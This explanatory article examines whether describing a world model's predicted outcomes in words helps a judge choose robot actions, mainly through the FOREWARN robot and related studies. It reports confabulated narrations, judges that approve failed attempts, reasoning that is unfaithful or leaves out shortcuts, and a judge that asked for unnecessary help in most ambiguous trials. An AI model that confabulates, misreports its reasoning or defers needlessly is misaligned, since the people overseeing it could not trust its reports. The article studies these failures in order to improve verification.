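# Does describing predicted outcomes in words help or hurt AI verification?

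## Predicting an outcome, describing it and judging it

Some AI systems choose an action in three steps. A model predicts what each possible action would lead to, a model describes each prediction in an ordinary sentence, and a judge reads the sentences and picks an action. The second step is optional, because a judge can also work from predicted images or directly from the predicting model's numerical output, as it does in several recent robots. It is not obvious whether designers should include the step. Putting a prediction into words could help the judge understand it, but it could also leave out a detail the judge needs. Evidence comes from robotics, software agents, image captioning, studies of how language models explain themselves, and psychology experiments in which people describe something they have seen.

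### A robot and a cup

A robot arm is instructed to serve a guest the cup of water on the table in front of it. The arm's control program, called a policy, learned to pick up cups by copying human demonstrations. In half of these the gripper took the cup by the handle, and in the other half it took the rim and touched the inside of the cup. The policy can therefore produce both grasps, but it doesn't reliably select the one that suits a guest who is about to drink.

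One remedy would be to retrain the policy, and another is to check its plans before the arm moves. The policy proposes six ways of reaching for the cup, and a second model predicts how each would turn out. A language model describes each prediction in a sentence such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". A judge, which may be the same language model, compares the six sentences with the instruction and picks a plan in which the robot grasps the handle.

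In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built and tested a robot that works this way. They also changed its instruction by adding that the cup's handle had oil on it, which made the rim the right place to hold. Only the judging has to change, because the six predictions stay the same and, in principle, so do the six sentences describing them.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, call the three stages outcome prediction, narration and verification. Their robot treats verification as a multiple-choice question whose options are the narrations and "none of the above". They include the last option because all the grasps that a policy proposes may be bad.

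### The parts of the process

The model that predicts the result of each grasp is a world model. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. In the cup example, the term means only a model that takes a situation and an action and predicts what will follow.

Some world models predict the next camera images. Others compress what the robot has seen and done so far into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how a given action will change it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires this state to hold more than the current camera view and to reflect the consequences of the agent's actions. People cannot read a latent state directly. Zhu stresses that it is a summary the model has built from partial observations,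 not the true state of the world. If a model encoded every situation as the same list of numbers, it would predict the next list perfectly, but the prediction would contain no information about the cup. A prediction can therefore be incomplete or wrong before anyone describes it.

A narration is a natural-language description of a predicted outcome. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that have no separate narrating step because they predict directly in text, for instance the page that would load if a web-browsing program clicked a link. Their text is the prediction, so it can only be checked against what would really happen. In the cup example, the sentence can also be compared with the prediction it describes.

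The judge is also called a verifier. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. In the kitchen scene, the context is the camera view plus the instruction, the candidate is one planned grasp, and the score can be a simple yes or no. The verifier can be a person, a fixed rule, a trained model or a signal from inside the policy itself. When it is a model, it is often a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input.

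A system can predict and judge an outcome without describing it in words. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a world model turns each candidate action into predicted images, and a value model scores how far those images advance the instruction. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a critic scores the sequence of predicted latent states directly against the goal, without using images. Both systems take their goals in words, but neither puts the predicted outcome into words.

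### What the judge gets to see

If the judge in the cup example receives the six sentences and nothing else about the outcomes, it faces a text bottleneck, meaning that it can learn about the predicted grasps only through the words. Yuan and colleagues' robot has the same bottleneck. It picks the option with the highest probability given the narrations and the instruction, and doesn't use the predicted images in that calculation. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to image recognition. One model writes captions for a photograph, a program removes any class names, and a classifier that never receives the photograph predicts the label from the remaining text.

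In a text supplement, the judge receives the predicted images along with the sentences. The words may draw attention to the handle, but the judge can still look at the picture. Cagliyan and colleagues contrast their design with an earlier one of this kind, in which the final classifier received both the generated explanation and the image features.

The bottleneck has long appealed to people who want reliable explanations. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a system that selects snippets from a document and passes only those to a second model, which makes the prediction. The paper counts the snippets as a faithful explanation because "this was the only text available to the predictor". This guarantees that the prediction was based on no other text, but not that the snippets were well chosen. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*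 (2020) examined the same pipeline with freely written explanations and found drawbacks. Explanations pointed to the answer more clearly when a model wrote them together with its answer than when it wrote only the explanation.

Narrating an outcome also differs from reasoning in writing about a verdict. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Similarly, a judge choosing a grasp might write that the guest will drink from the cup, so nothing should touch the inside, and that the second plan is best. A narration reports what would happen to the cup, while the chain of thought gives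 reasons for a decision about it and adds no new observation of the outcome. A judge that sees only narrations may still reason about them in writing, so one system can use both.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe two routes from the prompt to the answer. Information can pass through the written reasoning or bypass it. With a chain of thought, the direct route normally stays open because the model still has access to the prompt when it answers. A text supplement also leaves a route open, since information can pass through the predicted image instead of the sentence. A text bottleneck closes that route by design.

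A result about one arrangement therefore need not hold for another. If a narration omits where the gripper touches the cup, a judge in the bottleneck arrangement cannot recover that fact. A judge in the supplement arrangement can look at the picture, so the omission may do no harm, though a wrong sentence may still lead the judge to disbelieve what the picture shows. Chain of thought could improve a verdict by splitting a problem into steps, but that would be little evidence of whether a description of a grasp is any good.

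In *Read Before You Use*, Kim, Min and Jung (2026) compared captions as a bottleneck, replacing the images, and as a supplement, added to the images, on the same questions. A vision-language model answered 53.9% of questions about images in an agent's memory correctly when it saw the images alone. The effect of replacing the images depended on who wrote the captions. Reference captions from the dataset raised accuracy to 75.6%, while captions written by the model itself or by other models lowered it to between 46.9% and 48.6%. When the model saw its own captions alongside the images, accuracy was 52.1%. The large gain from reference captions deserves some caution because the researchers had kept only questions that could be answered from those captions and the rest of the memory. An average can also hide opposite effects. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual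 Question Answering* (2026) reports that a self-written caption beside the image raised accuracy on questions about the whole scene and lowered it on questions about details.

### Three questions inside "help or hurt"

The question of whether describing a predicted outcome in words helps verification combines at least three questions: what the description leaves out, whether what it includes is true, and whether the verdict depends on it.

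A true description can omit the detail needed to make a choice. "The robot grasps the cup" is true of both a handle grasp and a rim grasp, so it doesn't help choose between them. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their narrating model to mention such details. But no sentence mentions everything, and which omissions matter depends on the goal. As Kim and colleagues note, a caption stored for later use has to be written without knowing the questions to come. In both robot systems like the one in the cup example, the narrating model receives the instruction along with the prediction, so it can mention the details relevant to that instruction. But a description written for serving a guest may not contain what a later instruction about oil requires.

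Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested the effect of missing detail in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* They gave language-model judges a full record of what a software agent had done, then a less detailed view of the same record. Combining several small operations into one larger action made 31.0% of the previously correct verdicts wrong or unusable. Hiding a delegated helper's work did the same to 30.9%, and shortening the history did so to 20.3%. Restoring the detail recovered the correct verdict in 85.5% of the failures. These views were not narrations of predicted outcomes, so the percentages do not apply to the robot. The experiment does show that leaving out detail can cause a judge to fail where it had been correct, even if nothing it is told is false.

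Descriptive faithfulness is how accurately a narration reports the prediction it describes. If the predicted images show fingers inside the cup but the narration says they are gripping the handle, the narration is unfaithful. A fluent, specific falsehood like this is called a confabulation. A narration can also be faithful to a bad prediction. If the world model predicts a clean grasp where the real cup would tip over, an accurate description of that prediction will mislead the judge. Only a better world model can fix this, because the wording is already accurate.

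To test whether a verdict depends on the narration, a researcher can change the text and see whether the verdict changes. For example, they could replace "handle" with "rim" in one narration, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the judge still picks that plan. Barez and colleagues apply this idea to chains of thought, treating a statement as irrelevant to the answer if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer the same. For written reasoning, the wider property is reasoning faithfulness, meaning how accurately the text reflects what produced the verdict. Even when the narration is a bottleneck, the verdict may not depend on it, because the judge might always favour the first option on the list.

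A system can do well at predicting an outcome, describing it or judging it without doing well at the others. The judge may ignore a detailed, true description or base its verdict on a false one. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about chains of thought. They set three requirements and show that they are logically independent: the reasoning should contain enough to determine the answer, it should capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and changing it should change the answer. Barez and colleagues use the phrase "lossy, not false" for reasoning that leaves out a shortcut the model took but may still be useful once someone has checked it. Readers who dismiss such reasoning as unfaithful will lose useful information, but they will trust it too much if they assume it is complete.

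A system can score well on prediction, description and judgment and still make a bad choice. Yuan and colleagues observe that vision-language models are often overconfident judges even when the narrations are perfect, and an instruction may be too vague for any description to show which grasp the person wanted.

### The case for words and the case against

Describing predicted outcomes in words makes them easier for people to check. A person who reads that a robot is about to put its fingers in a guest's water can stop the arm, but could not spot the problem in a list of latent numbers. Li and colleagues make the same point about world models that predict in text, whose output people can read, edit and check. Words may also help when a language model is the judge. Language models learned mostly from text, and Wu and colleagues call natural language the model's "native representation". A judge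 that cannot interpret a latent state may still be able to interpret the statement that the gripper holds the handle, and may apply common sense about guests and drinking water. And because a description of an outcome need not include a verdict on it, the same description can be judged against several goals. If there is oil on the handle, the judge can reassess the same description, whereas a scoring model trained only to serve guests might need retraining.

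The argument against describing predicted outcomes in words is that a sentence leaves out part of the outcome, and the model writing it may not know what the judge will need. Free-form language does little to enforce completeness or consistency, as Li and colleagues concede. A model can also easily invent details, writing "by the handle" just as fluently when the prediction shows the rim. Worse, the qualities that make a narration convenient to check may lead people to think they have checked more than they have. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the text then look for the wrong fault. Without the text, they would at least have known to look inside the system.

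## What a description can lose and what it can add

The objection that a sentence leaves out part of the outcome can be stated exactly using mutual information, a measure from information theory of how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The objection is correct for a judge with unlimited ability to calculate, but a judge with ordinary limits can sometimes do better with the sentence than with the full outcome.

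### Why rewording cannot add information

Let S stand for the fact the judge needs, such as whether the cup will slip. P is the world model's prediction, T is the narration and V is the verdict. In a text bottleneck these form a chain, S → P → T → V. The narrating model knows about the cup only through the prediction, and the judge knows about the prediction only through the narration. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that information about the start of such a chain cannot increase further along it. This is the data-processing inequality:

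I(S; P) ≥ I(S; T) ≥ I(S; V)

Here I(S; P) is the mutual information between the slip and the prediction, and the other terms are defined the same way. If the narrating model always writes the same sentence for the same prediction, anyone who has the prediction can work out the sentence, so adding the sentence doesn't change their uncertainty about the slip. Replacing the prediction with the sentence therefore cannot lower that uncertainty. The result also holds if the wording varies at random, because the random part is unrelated to the slip.

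An ideal judge extracts everything its input reveals and reasons from it without error. Such a judge never gains by receiving a narration instead of the prediction, because it could write the narration itself from the prediction and reach the same decision. Receiving both wouldn't help it either.

The inequality assumes that the narrating model has no other source of facts about this particular cup. If it also had a second camera, its sentence could add information, though the designer could just as well send the camera's pictures to the judge. T also includes everything a reader could recover from the exact wording, including leakage (information beyond what the words plainly mean), so a person may learn less from the sentence than T contains.

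### When nothing is lost

Sometimes a description loses nothing that matters. In Tulsiani's example, someone tosses a coin many times to find out which of two known biases it has. The number of heads gives as much information about the bias as the full sequence of tosses, so the description can omit the order. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and the first inequality above becomes an equality for it.

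A narration can be sufficient in the same way, but only for a particular goal. If the only goal is to keep the gripper off the rim, "the robot grasps the cup by the handle" contains all the judge needs, and the narration can leave out the speed of the arm and the colour of the cup. If the goal is to avoid dropping the cup, the same sentence is not enough, because it omits how firmly the fingers close.

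### What a limited judge can gain

Real judges are far from ideal. *FailBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on recordings of robots attempting tasks and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. The models were reliable when the answer depended on which object had moved, but close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded 0.60 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. Cropping the picture to the region where the outcome was decided raised the strongest model's average score by 2.3 points without retraining. A crop contains no more information than the full picture, so an ideal judge would have gained nothing from it.

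Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that accounts for limits on the judge's computing power. Their example is an encrypted message intercepted from an opponent. The message contains a great deal of information about the opponent's plans by the standard measure, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but almost none that a reader without that power could use.

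Their definition starts from a predictive family, which is the set of prediction rules that the judge is able to use. Each rule turns an input into probabilities for the possible answers. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that turned out to be right, so confident mistakes cost the most. The lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can reach is the family's entropy, H. Usable information is the amount by which an input X lowers that entropy for an answer Y:

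I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

Here 𝒱 is the family of rules and ∅ means no input. If the family includes every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies. With a smaller family, the inequality can fail. For a family of rules that read ordinary language, the encrypted message has almost no usable information and the decrypted message has more, even though decryption added no new facts about the plans.

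A latent state can have a milder form of a cipher's problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may hold a lot of total information about an answer but little usable information if it encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form. Roughly, this means no simple weighting of the numbers will recover the answer. A narrating model that has learned to decode the latent state can express the result in words, which a language model can already use.

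Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss the wider puzzle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. By classical measures, a fixed calculation cannot meaningfully increase information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and the program AlphaZero learned superhuman play from little more than the rules of its games. Like Xu and colleagues, they resolve the puzzle by making information depend on the observer's computing power. Their measure concerns what a model can learn from a whole dataset, so it doesn't give a score for a single narration.

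Narration can help only if the narrating model is better than the judge at reading the prediction. That is plausible when someone has trained the narrator for the purpose, but less obvious when one untrained model does both jobs. Designers can test whether narration helps, because Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from a limited sample, with looser guarantees for more complex model families. In the cup example, a designer could train one judge on latent states and another on narrations of the same states, then compare their average penalties on new cases.

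The theory does not account for the harm that added text can do. Xu and colleagues require each family of rules to include some that ignore the input, so extra input can never raise the lowest average penalty. A real vision-language model may fail to ignore a useless sentence, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding the model's own captions to the images slightly lowered accuracy. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* attributes such losses to the caption drawing the model's attention away from the image.

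### A worked example

Suppose handle grasps and rim grasps are equally likely, and the cup slips in 20% of handle grasps and 60% of rim grasps. It then slips in 40% of all attempts, so a judge that always predicted "no slip" would be right 60% of the time. Suppose a judge reading the latent state is right 65% of the time.

Suppose the judge reads a perfect narration of where the gripper holds the cup instead of seeing the latent state. It should predict no slip when it reads "handle", which is right 80% of the time, and a slip when it reads "rim", which is right 60% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The narration has helped, although it came from the same latent state and doesn't mention slipping. An ideal judge would have reached at least 70% from the latent state, because it could have worked out where the gripper holds the cup.

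The sentence omits information the judge would need to exceed 70% accuracy. Uncertainty about the slip is 0.97 bits before the judge reads anything and 0.85 bits after it reads a perfect narration. Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, converts the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Here that minimum is about 27%, slightly below the 30% error rate of the best possible reader of the sentence.

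Real narrations are sometimes wrong. Say the narration gives the right grasp place with probability q, whichever grasp it is. When it is right, the judge predicts the slip correctly 70% of the time. When it is wrong, the judge makes the opposite prediction and is correct only 30% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The judge would be right 65% of the time, as often as when it reads the latent state, if q were 0.875. The narration therefore helps only if it is right more than 87.5% of the time. Researchers measured a q of 0.82 for a robot that narrates its predictions. At that rate the judge would be right 62.8% of the time, which is worse than reading the latent state and less than three points better than always predicting "no slip". Below q = 0.75, the judge would do better to ignore the narration.

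The loss from errors is even larger when measured in bits. A perfect narration provides 0.125 bits of information about the slip, while one that is right 82% of the time provides 0.050 bits, or 60% less.

A perfect narration can still mislead the judge about a single attempt. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information that applies to one case at a time and can be negative. In one attempt out of ten, the robot holds the handle and the cup slips anyway. The narration is true, but reading "handle" halves the judge's probability of a slip, from 40% to 20%. This makes the judge's forecast worse, so the information for that attempt is minus one bit.

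All of these numbers except the 0.82 are invented, and changing them would change the break-even point. If the judge reading the latent state were right at least 70% of the time, no description of the grasp place alone could improve on that accuracy.

### Changing the goal

Suppose the handle has oil on it and the goal is now to avoid the oil. The narration describes where the grasp is, so a judge using it is right 82% of the time. A slip detector does worse even if it never makes a mistake, because guessing the grasp place from its output works only 70% of the time. When it predicts a slip, the grasp is at the rim 75% of the time, and when it predicts no slip, the grasp is at the handle 67% of the time. With the 65% slip judge, the 70% falls to 56%, assuming that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the grasp and equally common for slips and non-slips.

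| What is available | Predicting a slip | Identifying the grasp place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% |
| Verdict of the 65% slip judge | 65% | 56% |
| Perfect slip detector | 100% | 70% |
| Narration of grasp place, 82% right | 62.8% | 82% |
| Perfect narration of grasp place | 70% | 100% |

Decision theorists have known since the 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision only when the second can be produced from the first by removing detail or adding noise. Neither a slip report nor a grasp description can be produced from the other this way, so which is better depends on the goal.

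The comparison slightly understates the usefulness of the latent state, which also contains the grasp location. A designer could train a new judge to find that location, but this takes examples and time, and neither is available when someone has just told the robot about the oil. Narration therefore makes most sense where goals change faster than anyone can retrain a judge. A machine that does only one job and has thousands of recorded outcomes to learn from will probably do better with a judge trained directly on its predictions.

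A longer narration could mention both the location and the firmness of the grip. But each extra detail is another chance for error, and someone has to know that it's worth including.

### Describing an outcome before or after the goal is known

If the narrating model writes before it knows the goal, it has to guess what will matter. Kim and colleagues measured how often this guess fails by replacing the reference captions with captions that models had written without seeing the questions. Only 60.8% to 67.3% of the questions remained answerable. An older study, *CapWAP* (2020), found that even the human captions used to train captioning systems left out information that people's questions required. Training the systems to write for the expected kind of question improved answers by an average of 8.0 points on F1, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. The gains were largest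 where the questions differed most from what ordinary captions cover.

A model can leave unneeded details out of a description if it is given the question that the description will be used to answer. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) used GPT-4o to caption the images in Brazilian university entrance exams, once with the exam question provided and once without. Captions written with the question were about half as long on average, but language models that read captions in place of the images did about equally well with either kind. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered 73.9% of the image questions correctly with the shorter captions, 74.1% with the longer ones and 66.8% with none.

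A description written for one question may leave out details that matter for another. *PromptCap* (2022) notes that captions synthesised for a particular question typically mention fewer of the things in the picture than general captions written by people. Compared with a description written before the goal is known, one written for a goal tends to cover fewer things in more detail and may omit the rest entirely. If a robot's instruction changes after the narrations are written, it is safer to narrate the predictions again.

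Knowing the goal can also lead a model to describe what it expects instead of what is there. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Describe, Don't Ask*, observe that asking for the colour of a bicycle assumes there is a bicycle, and that models trained on such questions tend to answer even when the object is missing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, measured a similar effect using 258 photographs and ten vision-language models. For each photograph, they chose an absent object that resembled one in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture showed a newspaper. Asked whether the absent object was there, the models were right 77.8% of the time on average. When the question assumed the object was there, such as by asking where it was, they rejected the false assumption only 43.5% of the time.

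Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, found the same pattern in five small models. All five recognised most objects that were present. But when asked about a detail of a plausible absent object, such as the logo on a baseball cap nobody was wearing, the best model rejected the assumption about 65% of the time and the worst about 6%. These rates probably overstate the danger for a robot's narrations, because telling it to serve a guest is not a trick question. But a prompt such as "describe how the gripper holds the handle" would invite the same error.

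Models acting as judges have a related tendency to approve failures. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and a record of an agent's attempt at it. Some models detected only half of the failures, and models sometimes wrote reasons for the wrong verdict. Having the model write down what good behaviour would look like before it saw the attempt raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points.

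Forensic scientists worry about the same problem in human examiners. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 170 examiners marked the features of a fingerprint from an unknown person, then saw a known person's print and could revise their marks. They added or deleted features in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. These revisions don't prove bias, because the first examination may have been careless and a second print can draw attention to features that are really there.

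Some laboratories therefore require examiners to record what they see in the unknown print before looking at the suspect's, and to document later changes separately. *Biased and Biasing* describes the general procedure, linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners start with the evidence so that the suspect's material doesn't shape how they read it.

A robot's narrating model could likewise describe each predicted grasp before receiving the instruction, then add whatever the instruction calls for and mark it as an addition. A fixed set of questions could keep the first description specific. Shen and colleagues use fixed prompts about features such as colours, counts, attached items and layout, without naming any object in the picture. A similar set for grasping could cover where the fingers touch, how firmly they close and whether anything spills. The answers would be enough for both the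 thirsty guest and the oily handle, but not for a goal that depends on something missing from the set, such as whether the cup is hot.

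## A robot that describes its predicted actions before choosing one

If narration is most useful when goals change, a robot that narrates should keep working when given a new instruction, while one with a judge trained for the old goal should fail. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on a real robot arm, using a system called FOREWARN. The arm's three tasks were to serve the cup, pick up a bag of crisps without crushing them, and move a fork into a bowl while keeping the fork clean enough to eat with.

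### From a hundred plans to one

The policy learned each task from 100 demonstrations by people operating the arm remotely. Before the arm moves, FOREWARN samples 100 action plans from the policy. Many are nearly the same, so a program sorts them into six groups of similar motions and averages each group into one candidate plan.

The world model that predicts each candidate's result uses a published design, DreamerV3. The researchers trained it on 300 recordings per task, including some failures so that it could learn to predict bad outcomes as well as good ones. For each candidate, it produces a sequence of latent states, and the system keeps 16 of them. The system uses only the most likely future, so if a grasp might hold or slip, the judge receives only one of those outcomes.

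The narrating model is adapted from Llama 3.2, a vision-language model from Meta with 11 billion parameters. One part of Llama normally converts pictures into vectors that its language part can process. The researchers replaced that part with the world model and added a layer that converts each latent state into a vector of the same kind, so the narrating model doesn't need a picture of the predicted outcome. People wrote a sentence about what the robot did in each recording, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to produce those sentences from the latent states.

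The same model then chooses among the six narrations in a second query. The two queries take 3.7 seconds in total, including 1.3 seconds for the narrations.

### How accurate the narrations were

Standard measures of text similarity were of little use for checking the narrations, because a sentence about grasping the handle shares most of its words with one about grasping the rim. The researchers instead judged by hand whether each narration matched a correct description of what the robot did. They tested two versions of FOREWARN and three alternatives on the cup and the bag.

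| Narrating model | What it received | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | True future latent states | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| FOREWARN | Predicted latent states | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, no world model | Current images and planned movements | 37% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | Real images of the outcome | 61% | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | Predicted images of the outcome | 36% | 33% | 35% |

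The 82% accuracy reflects errors of both prediction and description. Accuracy rises only to 85% with the true future states, so most of the errors seem to arise when the system encodes an outcome and puts it into words. The paper, however, attributes most of the system's failures to the world model, based on a separate breakdown of 20 trajectories in which the world model predicted 80% of the cup outcomes and 75% of the bag outcomes correctly. The two results may be compatible, because the encoder is part of the world model and even the version with true future states depends on it.

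Without a world model, the narrations were too inaccurate to help much. Llama had to work out the consequences of planned movements written as numbers, and it was right 37% of the time. A robot that chose plans from these narrations succeeded in 27% of its attempts at the three tasks, compared with 20% for the policy with no judge and 73% for FOREWARN.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did poorly even with real images. Its prompt for the cup task included a warning not to hallucinate the point of contact. In one example with the bag, it wrote that the gripper was holding the edge of the bag when it was actually holding the middle. But these figures don't show that latent states are easier to describe than pictures, because the two narrating models differed in training as well as input, and the researchers did not fine-tune any model on pictures of the outcomes. The predicted pictures were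 also only 64 pixels on each side.

### Known goals and new goals

Two of the comparison systems used the world model without describing its predictions in words. One was a classifier, a small network that labels a single plan a success or a failure based on its predicted latent states. The other was the adapted Llama model, fine-tuned instead to take all six sequences of latent states and list the acceptable plans by number. Each system then picked at random among the plans it had accepted.

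After testing every system on the training instructions, the researchers gave new instructions that reversed which grasp was best. The new cup instruction was the one about the oily handle. The new bag instruction was to hold it securely, so the arm should squeeze the middle instead of taking a corner. For the fork, the goal changed from hygiene to the largest possible contact area, so the arm should grasp the tines instead of the handle.

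| System | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new goal | Bag, new goal | Fork, new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with no judge | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Latent-state classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Model that outputs plan numbers | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Narration without a world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

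On the familiar goals, FOREWARN and the classifier had identical success rates, so narration made no measurable difference. On the new goals, FOREWARN's success rate barely fell, while the classifier did worse than the policy with no judge. Choosing at random would have done about as well as the policy, which succeeded with the oily cup half the time. The classifier failed with it every time, so it must have been recognising the grasps quite reliably and choosing the wrong one.

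### Were the words responsible?

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to interpret predicted outcomes as text to handle new goals. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the systems without narration never had a fair chance to learn to follow a new goal. The classifier receives only latent states, and its training labels recorded success under the first instruction. Its input didn't change when someone mentioned the oil, so it kept choosing the handle.

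In a second experiment, the researchers used the systems as monitors that judge one plan at a time as good or bad. The classifier judged 90% of the cup plans correctly under the first instruction and 10% under the second. Reversing its answers would have made it right 90% of the time again. The latent states still contained the necessary information about the grasp, and the classifier still extracted it, but it lacked the goal. For the bag, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%, so reversed answers would have been right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for FOREWARN.

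FOREWARN was also right about 90% of the cup plans under the first instruction, although its world model predicted only 80% of the outcomes correctly. So at least two of its 18 correct verdicts must have followed a wrong prediction, which can easily happen when the only answers are yes and no.

One monitor without narration, another version of the adapted Llama model, did receive the instruction. It read the latent states and the task description and answered "success" or "failure", but it was right about only 15% of the plans for the oily cup. All its training labels came from the first instruction, so nothing in its training taught it what a different instruction would mean. The paper's appendix similarly attributes the results of this model and the classifier to overfitting to the training task description. The model that outputs plan numbers is also weak evidence, because it performed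 poorly even under the familiar instructions, succeeding only 40% of the time with the bag and 50% with the fork.

FOREWARN also learned from descriptions that could serve many goals, while the other systems learned from verdicts about one goal. Some of FOREWARN's advantage may come from these richer labels.

The missing control is a judge that takes the latent states and the instruction as input, is trained on outcomes labelled under many goals, and is then tested on a new goal. If it handled the oily cup as well as FOREWARN does, the benefit would have come from training the judge to use its goal, and the narration would be unnecessary. If it failed, the case for words would be much stronger. People could relabel the existing robot recordings under other goals, so the control would need no new ones. A simpler check would be to train the classifier to identify which part of the object the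 gripper holds, and to use a fixed rule to determine which part suits each goal. This would show whether the richer labels were enough by themselves.

FOREWARN's result is still useful in practice because the system needed no examples of the second goal. Its language model could already infer what oil on a handle implies. In the breakdown of 20 trajectories, the model's reasoning about the new goals was correct 90% of the time for the cup and 85% for the bag.

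The samples are small. The paper reports 20 trials for each method, but its error margins fit ten, and all 30 success rates in the comparison are multiples of 10%, which would be unlikely with 20 trials. If there were ten, FOREWARN's eight successes with the oily cup against the classifier's none are very unlikely to be luck. Its six successes against two with the fork are less convincing, because two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time. The tie on familiar goals is also imprecise. Each system succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, but the true difference could be about 20 percentage points either way.

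### A judge that can decline or ask

FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans. In a 2026 follow-up from the same laboratory, Yuan and colleagues let the judge answer "none of the above". They tested a robot arm that puts a cup into one of two bins. In 5 of the 20 test scenarios with clear instructions, none of the sampled plans placed the cup as instructed. The option helps only if the judge can tell such scenarios from those where at least one plan follows the instruction.

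Their robot also differs from FOREWARN in using a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, without fine-tuning to describe the world model's predicted images. The prompt includes labelled example pictures. The model reports facts such as which bin the cup is in and whether it is upright, which are coarser than those in FOREWARN. Another Gemini model judges the narrations.

The judge's overconfidence shows in an example where a user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sampled plans put it in the right-hand hole. Asked directly for its choice, the judge strongly favours that hole and overlooks the possibility that the user is left-handed. To correct this, the researchers divide the judge's question into parts. The judge lists what the user might mean, estimates the probability of each meaning, and then scores the options separately under each one. The probability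 of an option y is

P(y) = Σ P(y | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

where the sum runs over the possible meanings. If "left" and "right" are equally likely, the right-hand hole and "none of the above" each end up with a probability of about one half, because no plan would satisfy a left-handed user.

A method called conformal prediction then uses these probabilities to decide when the robot should act. The researchers collected 80 scenarios and marked every correct option in each. A scenario's score is one minus the lowest probability the judge gave to any correct option at any stage of the task, so a high score means the judge gave a very low probability to a correct option. For a target of 85%, they sorted the scores and took the 69th smallest as the threshold, q. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with probability at least 1 − q.

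If q were 0.65, the robot would keep options with a probability of 0.35 or more. When the judge gives the left bin 0.90, only that option remains and the robot acts. When it gives the left bin 0.48 and the right bin 0.45, both remain and the robot asks the user which one to use. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over, and a small additional model learns from the corrections.

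With ambiguous instructions such as "just put the cup away", the policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials and a FOREWARN-style judge without calibration in 50%. Adding calibration and clarifying questions raised success to 65% and cut the share of trials in which the robot carried out a plan that failed, from 40% to 10%. Part of this gain came from the user's answers, which the uncalibrated robot never requested. Retraining on human corrections then raised success to 80%. With clear instructions, success rose from 80% to 85%, a difference of one trial in 20.

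In a simulated task where the arm places a nut on a peg, the uncalibrated judge also asked for unnecessary help. With ambiguous instructions, it did so in 60% of trials, which was the main reason it never succeeded. The calibrated version succeeded in 55% of trials. With clear instructions, it did slightly worse than the uncalibrated judge, succeeding in 60% of trials compared with 65%. When the researchers had the judge reason step by step before scoring the options, some versions found ambiguity almost everywhere and asked for clarification nearly every time.

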